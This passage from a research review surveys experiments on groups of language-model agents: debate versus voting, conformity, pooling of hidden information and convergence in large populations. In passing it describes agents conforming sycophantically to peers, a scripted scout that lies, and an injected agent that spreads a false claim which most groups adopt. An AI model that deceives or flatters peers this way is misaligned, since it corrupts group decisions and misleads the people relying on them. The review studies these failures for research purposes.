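Copies of one model that all see one another satisfy the third assumption, and Choi and colleagues extend the result to more varied groups by tracking an average for the whole group. The second assumption is the main weakness. Supporters of debate expect agents to adopt right answers because those answers come with better arguments, but the theorem's model leaves arguments out. The theorem therefore can't show that arguments don't help, but it does show that any improvement would require agents to switch to right answers more often than to equally popular wrong ones. The gap between 40% and 32% that Hao and colleagues measured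 is an advantage of this kind.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but the vote often became less accurate. Across seven tasks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1% of the time, and a vote of five copies was right 76.9% of the time. When all five copies read one another's answers before voting, the vote was right 73.8% of the time after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five.

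Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if each agent remains as accurate as before, because it makes the agents' answers more alike and so reduces the number of effective votes. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate brings them to full agreement without changing their individual accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time. On arithmetic problems, the vote's accuracy fell from 99% to 67% after three rounds. Greater agreement alone would not normally lower it below the 81% that a single agent scored, so debate probably did some harm that the theorem doesn't account for.

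Hao and colleagues found that the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning turned 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. It also used 57% more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

### Ten copies of one model

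*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested debate in larger groups. Each group consisted of ten copies of one small model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before revising its own answer. In one control, the copies revised alone, and in the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether any extra text would have the same effect. All three conditions ended in a vote.

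GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and logic. "Agreement" is the average share of the group that gave the most common answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model and problem set | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated text | Accuracy: revising alone | Agreement: debate | Agreement: revising alone |
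|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 |

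Revising alone beat debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement substantially without making the group more accurate, so anyone who took the higher agreement as a sign of better answers would have been wrong.

On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers, but they switched to many different answers instead of converging on one. That looks more like confusion from a long prompt than like conformity.

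On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but in the control, copies that revised alone ended with 82% agreement, which suggests that many of the agents would have reached the same answer anyway.

They also report that Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers on this set and abandoned only 12.9% of their right ones, and they blame the vote for wasting this advantage. But the two percentages apply to different numbers of answers. If about 60% of the answers were right to begin with, the agents abandoned about as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones, roughly 8% of the total in each case, so there was little net gain for the vote to lose.

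The experiment provides little evidence about larger models or agents with different roles. Cutting each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens may also have removed some arguments that could have helped.

### When most of the group starts wrong

An average over many questions can hide that some groups move toward the right answer while others move away from it. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) sorted groups by how many members were right at the start. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct final consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. Groups that started mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. The turning point came when roughly 36% to 39% of members were right at the start. It may be below half because wrong agents can split between several wrong options.

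Hu's groups tended to enlarge whatever majority they began with, unlike the neutral process in *Debate or Vote*, where a group that starts with 30% right answers would on average stay at 30%. If debate helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones, overall accuracy can stay flat while the group becomes less reliable where a user most needs a second opinion.

Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 did not help. Mixed groups of models scored 60% to 66%, below their best member's 71% to 77%. When a minority had the right answer, the majority outvoted it at least 71% of the time, although this figure is based on 5 to 21 questions per run. The groups were small and mostly used models from one family.

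An agent can accept good corrections and refuse bad ones only if it can tell whether its original answer was right, because a change does harm exactly when the original was right. Hu measured how well a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to answers, and its internal activity indicate whether its answer is right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the best of these signals ranks the right one higher between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and question set. In a simulation, preventing the slide into wrong consensus required a signal that ranks the right answer higher about 96% of the time.

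Hao and colleagues had the same problem when they told the most conformist agents to think independently. The instruction reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer, and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### Replaying human discussions

These experiments compare agents with other agents. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) instead compares agents with people who had discussed the same puzzle.

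In the Wason card puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, the visible faces might be A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people overlook the 7 and choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is behind it. In the groups that Shao used, only 11% of participants were right before the discussion and 33% after it.

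Shao replayed 100 of these group discussions with one agent in place of each participant. Each agent received that person's first answer as its own and was told to reason from it and defend it. It did not receive the other participants' first answers or any of the original conversation. Agents could speak or pass, and then each gave a final answer. All were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, run in either an ordinary chat mode or a reasoning mode.

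People reached full consensus, meaning identical final choices, in only 24% of the 100 groups. But about a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the records kept their old answers, which made consensus look rarer than it was. Agents almost always posted. In the 45 groups where every person posted, people reached full consensus 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the gaps were almost the same when calculated from the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups.

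Shao also ran the puzzle with each agent's messages hidden from the others, and with the card faces replaced by the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle". The table shows the percentage of all 100 groups that agreed on a right or a wrong answer.

| Version of the puzzle | Chat mode: all right | Chat mode: all wrong | Reasoning mode: all right | Reasoning mode: all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
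| Original, messages hidden | 26.3 | 4.7 | 91.0 | 0 |
| Original, messages visible | 55.0 | 32.0 | 88.3 | 11.7 |
| Reworded, messages visible | 36.7 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 74.0 |

In chat mode, most of the agreement came from the discussion. Seeing messages roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but raised the share that agreed on a wrong one almost sevenfold, from 4.7% to 32.0%.

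In reasoning mode, the agents agreed almost as often when they couldn't see one another's messages as when they could. This suggests that shared priors, the knowledge and habits that copies of a model have in common, mattered more than social pressure. The model seems to have solved a familiar puzzle and discarded the answers it was supposed to defend. Only 17% of agents in this mode kept their assigned answer throughout, compared with 35% in chat mode. Peers still had some effect, since agents agreed on a wrong answer only when they could see one another's messages.

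The reworded puzzle has the same logic, but the familiar answer no longer fits. In reasoning mode, the agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, and in 74.0% they agreed on a wrong answer. A shared error is the natural explanation, but Shao did not run the reworded puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from one another, so peer influence could also have contributed. The rule also reads less naturally in the new wording, which may have made the puzzle harder.

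Agents sometimes converge less than people do. In a small replay of a classroom discussion among 20 students in five groups, the students' views moved much closer together than the agents' did. The discussion was about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer for copies of a model to converge on.

### Public agreement and private judgment

People sometimes go along with a view that most of them privately reject, because each wrongly thinks the others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Sheshanarayana and colleagues built a test called PHANTOM-BENCH to measure phantom consensus, a similar pattern in agents.

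The test has 480 scenarios from finance, content moderation, hiring, health privacy and workplace safety. In each scenario, four copies of a model choose whether to proceed, block, or send the case for further review. In one, a bank's client wants to transfer $5 million through several new anonymous digital wallets. The paperwork is complete but the explanation is vague, so the correct choice is further review. The peers' comments lean towards approval without recommending it: "From a paperwork perspective, they have checked the boxes."

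Each agent decides under five conditions:

- **Private:** it sees only the case.
- **Leaning comments:** it sees comments that hint at a particular wrong choice, and also estimates what its peers privately think.
- **Neutral comments:** it sees comments that favour no choice.
- **Stated majority:** it reads that most other agents support the wrong choice.
- **Private decisions revealed:** it sees the leaning comments and what the other three agents decided in private.

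The table gives the accuracy of five of the nine models tested. The last column shows how often at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right after the leaning comments. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Private | Neutral comments | Leaning comments | Stated majority | Private decisions revealed | Group failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 |
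| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 72.5 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 34.6 | 56.1 | 13.5 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 9.8 |

The private-public gap is the drop in accuracy from the private condition to the condition with leaning comments. It was largest for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 47.8 percentage points. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the smallest gap, 12.7 points, and the fewest group failures. The results with neutral comments show that extra text alone does not explain most of these drops. Llama is an exception, since neutral comments lowered its accuracy slightly more than leaning ones did.

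Revealing the private decisions restored nearly all the lost accuracy for most models, without telling the agents the correct answer. Qwen-2.5-7B's agents returned to the right choice in 99.6% of the cases where the comments had misled them. Llama's agents did so in 62.3% of such cases, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

It is less clear that agents went wrong because they misjudged their peers. Gemini-3.5-Flash misjudged the private majority more often than Qwen-2.5-7B (77% of the time versus 56%), yet Qwen made far more group errors. The recovery doesn't settle the question either, because a model that simply follows its peers would also recover once it saw their decisions. Those peers are copies of the same model and were mostly right in private.

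The main limit of the test is that Sheshanarayana and colleagues scripted the comments rather than taking them from the agents whose private judgments they are supposed to reflect. An agent that reads comments in which three other agents lean towards approval can reasonably conclude that they favour approval, and its prompt includes an instruction to base its estimate on the comments alone. Its estimate counts as an error only because the comments misrepresent the other agents. The agent may also reasonably treat the comments as evidence about the case, since they mention relevant considerations and the other agents may have noticed something it missed. The results therefore show that such comments can outweigh a sound judgment, but not how often agents would write misleading ones themselves.

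YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, let the agents write their own comments. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. In the prompts, YS told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy and 4 that they supported it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public.

The prompts also told opponents that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy. Without those instructions, the range was still 52% to 92%. But YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conformity, so some of the measured conformity may be ordinary tact. The prompt also assigned the role of opponent, so the opposition is weaker evidence of a hidden judgment than an answer the agent had worked out for itself.

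After two rounds of discussion, YS inserted a message from a dissenter who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. Among people, one dissenter can sometimes set off a rapid change in public opinion. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios (none for Kimi-K2.7). For GPT-4o, it rose that much in 48% of scenarios.

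## Why do groups of agents overlook facts that one member knows?

In the bridge example, the group could agree on 1923 because one agent never mentioned a report that the bridge was still unfinished in 1930. This can happen without conformity, since agents that never hear about the report may sincerely judge 1923 to be the better answer.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with hidden profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and facts that only one member knows favour the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each student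 read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Together the four students still had all eight good points, yet only 18% of these groups chose A.

Although the students knew that others might have different information, discussion tended to strengthen their first impressions. In the version that most favoured candidate B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% after it.

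The "best" candidate here is only the one with the most good points, and a student could reasonably weigh those points differently. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed this ambiguity by giving each characteristic a rating and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

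### How a discussion repeats what everyone knows

Suppose four agents must hire either Ana or Ben, and every strength counts equally.

| | Strengths all four agents know | Strengths only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben** | Experience, references, degree, fluent French | None |
| **Ana** | Experience, references | Safety award (agent 1), lower staff turnover (agent 2), lower costs (agent 3), new booking system (agent 4) |

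Ana has six strengths and Ben has four, but each agent knows only three of Ana's. The discussion might then go as follows:

1. Every agent compares four strengths with three and prefers Ben.
2. Agent 1 speaks first. Six of the seven strengths it knows are familiar to everyone, so it will probably mention one of those, and the others learn nothing.
3. The other agents are in the same position. They repeat Ben's experience and his French, and each repetition sounds like further support.
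4. All four notice that they agree, and they vote for Ben.

Stasser and Titus explain the second and third steps by chance, since a fact has one chance to come up for each member who knows it. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with 30% probability, a fact that four members know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 3.0 of Ben's strengths and 2.7 of Ana's, even though Ana has more.

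An agent will prefer Ana only if it hears about at least two of the three strengths it didn't know she had, which happens 22% of the time. Stasser and Titus expect people to argue mainly for the candidate they already prefer. If agents do the same, and this makes them half as likely to mention Ana's strengths, the chance falls to 6%.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for agents. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share.

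In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two destinations look better. Each leader also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

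The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the only option left is the driveway to North Hill. No single fact looks decisive, so an agent can't easily tell that the other agents need to know the one it has.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents that each had only some of the facts chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, scoring 67.1%, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

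To find out where the process fails, the researchers varied the procedure for GPT-4.1 on three tasks. The table shows how often agents answered correctly after the discussion. Agents that had all the facts and no discussion answered correctly 73.3% of the time.

| Procedure | Right after discussion (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0 |
| Agents know that others may have different facts | 36.7 |
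| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7 |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2 |
| Every agent must state all its facts at the start | 96.7 |

When every agent could see all the facts, they had little trouble combining them. Summaries didn't help, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't said. The agents neither ask for missing facts nor recognise that their own may be new to the group. In the transcripts, agents using the better models made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me", while those using weaker models quickly agreed on a destination. The researchers suspect that training rewards agreement and fluent text more than asking questions, but they did not test this.

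Part of the failure comes from the set-up. The standard prompt limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't hint that the agents had different facts, so an agent had little reason to use a message to share facts that only it had. But telling agents that their facts differed raised accuracy only to 36.7%, and even when they were told to share everything, accuracy stayed well below the level reached when they were forced to disclose their facts.

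Longer discussions did not reliably help either. Accuracy peaked at 23.3% with 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% with 20. Discussion also helped less in larger groups, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one percentage point with seven. That trend is uncertain, because the three largest group sizes had only five tasks each and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

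People have the same difficulty. On the same three tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion closed about half the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) provide further support for the diagnosis by testing 12 models on HiddenBench. When agents spoke in a fixed order, groups using DeepSeek-v4-Pro chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 95% when every agent had all the facts. The researchers then added a controller that chose who should speak next and whether to request new evidence, ask for clarification or challenge the leading answer. With simple rules for these choices, average accuracy across the models rose from 26% to 83%. Accuracy fell most when the controller could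 no longer ask an agent that had said little to share its facts. The reported percentages suggest that the controlled runs covered only 45 of the 65 tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The conference version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports a similar improvement when each agent has to bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading guess.

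Sharing facts may not be enough on harder problems. *SILO-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents on computations that require data from many of them, finds that agents communicate actively but fail to use what they receive. Groups of more than 50 agents never succeeded on its most complex tasks. HiddenBench's facts are easier to combine, so it mainly tests whether agents bring them up.

### Trusting too much and too little

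An agent that hears a new fact must also decide whether to believe it. Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) use the company's own Claude models to examine this decision from opposite sides.

In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The listener's instructions don't suggest that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap. If one scout calls a road fast and two others call it slow, the listener has reason to doubt the first scout from then on.

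Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that trusts every scout and one that ignores the liar once two others contradict it. Newer models came closer to the second strategy. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

The second experiment is a hidden profile test. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job applicants or two investments, and then vote. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often most of the group voted for the better option. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Choosing at random would succeed half the time, so the shared facts must have misled the weaker groups.

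Anthropic concludes that performance on this test improves with model intelligence, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding. Both results can hold if solving the task alone is not enough to succeed in a group. The weaker Claude models also did very well alone but badly in groups, so Mythos 5's advantage must come from how it handles the discussion.

In one experiment the listener gives a lone source too much weight, while in the other the group gives one too little. If a developer instructs agents to discount any claim that only one source makes, the agents will resist the lying scout better, but they will also dismiss the colleague who has the decisive fact. Telling them to give such claims more weight has the reverse effect. Anthropic therefore argues that a general increase in either scepticism or trust can't fix both problems.

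Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model need not trade one ability for the other. The liar contradicts scouts who observed the same road, whereas a hidden fact usually contradicts nothing the others have seen. An agent could therefore distrust a lone report when others who could have known disagree, and give it more weight when nobody else could have known.

A liar could exploit that rule by claiming knowledge that nobody can check. Human institutions deal with this partly through incentives. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Anthropic points out that agents have no comparable arrangements yet.

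### Facts that disappear during discussion

In a hidden profile task, agents may never mention the decisive fact. Wan and colleagues studied what happens to facts that agents have already stated. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each paired with a yes/no question. GPT-5 reduced each case to at most 15 short facts and marked those that could influence the answer as critical. Human checkers agreed with these labels about 77% of the time.

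Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, and wrote a first post that mentioned all its facts. In each of three further rounds, it read its own previous post and those of the agents connected to it, then wrote a new post. GPT-5 checked which facts each post still contained. A fact counted as surviving if at least one agent still mentioned it.

The table shows the percentage of critical facts that had disappeared from the whole group after three rounds, when all agents could read each other's posts.

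| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 21.7 | 28.3 |

Some loss is inevitable when agents have to fit a discussion into one paragraph. Each new prompt contained only the latest posts, so a fact missing from all of them was permanently lost. However, when GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their posts on the news stories without reading anyone else's, only 19.2% of the critical facts disappeared, so most of the loss depended on interaction. One likely reason is that responding to other agents takes up space that an agent would otherwise use for its own facts. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 also wrote the shortest summaries of the three models, which may explain why it lost the most facts.

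The facts that remained were more general than those that were lost. GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts would give a seriously misleading picture of the case in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories.

It is harder to show that losing facts causes wrong decisions. Wan and colleagues chose dilemmas on which people agreed and which a single model answered correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, groups of agents got about 19% of them wrong. But the agents also started with assigned answers, which could have led some groups to the wrong answer even if no facts had been lost.

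Telling agents to be stubborn preserved much more of their disagreement but made little difference to how many facts the groups kept. Mixing models from three companies helped more. These groups kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while groups of different GPT models kept 35.7%.

A group that loses facts can also become easier to mislead. In a further test, Wan and colleagues added one agent that argued for a false claim about a news story. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final group outputs, even though the honest agents together held the article's facts and GPT-4.1 identified every such claim as false when it had the full article. These groups trusted a lone false source and did not pool the facts that would have refuted it, which are the two failures Anthropic describes.

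### Agreeing on the answer but not the reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while their reasons become less alike. Wang and Yang measured this with three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B that answered about 1,000 medical questions, first separately and then after one round of debate. Their measure, called CARA, looks only at agents that chose the majority answer and works as follows:

1. Split each agent's explanation into steps.
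2. Compare each step with every step in another agent's explanation. A pair scores −1 if a language model trained to detect contradictions flags it. Otherwise, its score is the similarity in meaning between the two steps, as estimated by another model.
3. Keep each step's best match, and average these scores in both directions.
4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and average it over all pairs of agents.

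For example, if one agent's two steps have best matches of 0.9 and 0.7 and the other's have 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.75, which becomes 0.875 after rescaling.

The table shows the two parts of the measure separately. MedQA has four options per question, and MedThink-Bench usually has more.

| Question set | Contradictions before debate | After debate | Similarity before debate | After debate |
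|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Debate left accuracy essentially unchanged. Wang and Yang conclude that it hides contradictions without bringing the agents' reasoning together.

The evidence for this is mixed. After debate, about 15% of the questions no longer had two agents with the same answer, so they dropped out of the comparison. If all of them had counted as full of contradictions, the apparent improvement would have disappeared. The drop in similarity was also small on both sets, although a smaller test with Llama 3.3 found a much larger drop. The measure is rough, since a contradiction counts only if the step has no better match elsewhere in the other explanation, and the scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with the ratings of medically trained annotators.

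A comparison of the agents' explanations is easier to interpret. MedThink-Bench lists points that experts consider important to the reasoning. Explanations given after debate covered a smaller share of them, by 8.6 percentage points, than explanations from agents that had answered independently. This resembles the loss of facts that Wan and colleagues found.

Whether less similar reasons are a defect depends on how they differ. In the atropine example, the agents' explanations contradict one another, and a doctor who relied on a false one could make a mistake with the next patient. But if one agent diagnoses pneumonia from a chest scan and another from a blood test and the patient's cough, the diagnosis has more support than if both had cited the scan. Wang and Yang classify such "complementary reasoning" as a severe failure. It accounted for 23 of the 50 correct MedQA answers with the lowest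 scores, and for 18 of the 50 on MedThink-Bench.

That classification seems mistaken if the reasons are true and each supports the answer by itself. Very similar reasons can even be a warning sign, because agents can also produce them by copying each other. Wang and Yang also tried a stricter debate format that made the agents' reasons much more alike, but accuracy did not improve.

Agents that give different reasons for the same answer do not necessarily support it independently. A model can choose an answer first and then write a plausible justification, so three copies with the same mistaken belief could produce three different explanations. The explanations are better evidence when the agents gave them before reading one another's answers and someone can check each one separately.

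## How does a large population of agents settle on one answer?

Most of the groups discussed so far had ten members or fewer. In a population of hundreds or thousands, agents may interact only in pairs, and there may be no final vote, but the population can still settle on one answer. The process is easiest to see in choices that have no right answer, because knowledge of the facts can't explain why the agents converge.

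### The naming game

In the naming game, pairs of players try to choose the same name without arranging it beforehand. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had populations of 24 agents play it with ten letters as the names. Each game goes as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, the list of letters in random order, and a record of its last five games. The record includes what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it won or lost.
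3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, and the program picks another pair.

The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, and agents are rewarded only for matching their partner. At first, two agents match only about once in ten games. But agents tend to repeat a letter that has worked, so a letter that happens to produce a few early matches spreads, which makes further matches on it more likely. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by about round 15, with each agent playing one or two games per round on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached a convention, as did populations that chose from 26 letters.

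The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won far more often than others. When the list included the whole alphabet, agents nearly always opened with A, so the population settled on A. With the ten-letter list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable preference in their first game, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

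They traced the bias to its origin in a version with only two letters, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1 70B. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with chance, but 56.3% in their third. The imbalance came from how the model responded to mixed records. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. After the reverse record, Q against M and then M against Q, an unbiased agent would choose Q equally often, but the model did so only 45.1% of the time. A test of an agent's first choice can't reveal this bias, because the agent has no record yet.

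*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the game rewards matching and that such rewards are known to produce conventions. The agents' convergence is therefore not very surprising. The collective bias is more informative, since nothing in the rules favours one letter over another.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents can also converge without any reward. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", split evenly at the start. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others ("your friends") with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not tell them to agree.

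In groups of 50 agents with about ten turns each, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One formula describes nine of the ten models well. Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first option is then

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

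Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose the first option leads by 60% to 40%, so m = 0.2. An agent chooses it 50% of the time if β = 0, 60% if β = 1, and 77% if β = 3. At β = 1, agents choose the leading option about as often as it already occurs, so the lead doesn't grow. When β is above 1, the lead grows.

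Full agreement requires a stronger majority force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2β) therefore disagree with the majority, and this number is below one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A group of 50 with β = 1.5 would stay near a split of 93% to 7%.

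As groups grow, the required force rises, but for most models the actual force falls. The two cross at a critical size, beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely:

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

In another test, 150 Llama agents split into two groups whenever they failed to agree, and each group then tried again. They kept splitting until the groups were small enough to reach agreement. One of these final groups had 25 members.

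Models with better scores on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes, but the evidence at the top of the range is limited. An earlier version of the paper reports only one timed run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents. The comparison with people is also rough. It uses Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, usually put at 150 to 300. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

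### How group size changes the outcome

A larger population can also settle on a different answer from a smaller one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game again, this time with 11 pairs of socially loaded words such as "man" and "woman", and tests four models.

Running thousands of language models at once would be expensive, so the researchers simulated the agents instead. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each record, and the simulated agents chose according to these probabilities. The simulations closely matched games between real LLM agents.

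"Collective misalignment" here means that the population's choice departs from the preference of a single agent with an empty record. It doesn't mean that the choice conflicts with human values. Interaction between agents can produce it in three ways:

- **Amplification:** the population chooses the word that single agents prefer, but more consistently than they do.
- **Creation:** single agents have no preference, but the population does.
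- **Reversal:** the population chooses the word that single agents prefer less.

Whether a population reverses the preference of single agents can depend on its size. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Populations of different models can also settle on different answers when their single agents behave alike. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

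The effect of size is clearest in a case where single agents were neutral. GPT-4o populations that chose between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in the following share of runs:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches can lead the agents to agree on either word. In a large group, chance mostly averages out, and the model's slight bias toward one word decides the result. Above a threshold size, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and around 10,000 for another.

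The outcome is then predictable, but only if you know how the model responds to every possible record. A test of single agents with empty records can predict the wrong word. Repeating the whole experiment doesn't show whether the answer is a good one, because a large population gives the same answer every time for reasons unrelated to its quality. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that such an outcome should no longer count as a norm, since a norm must be able to turn out differently.

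These results seem to contradict those of De Marzo and colleagues, whose larger groups had more trouble agreeing. Flint and colleagues point to a difference in what the agents see. Their agents see only one partner at a time, while De Marzo's read a list of the entire population, which gets longer as the group grows.

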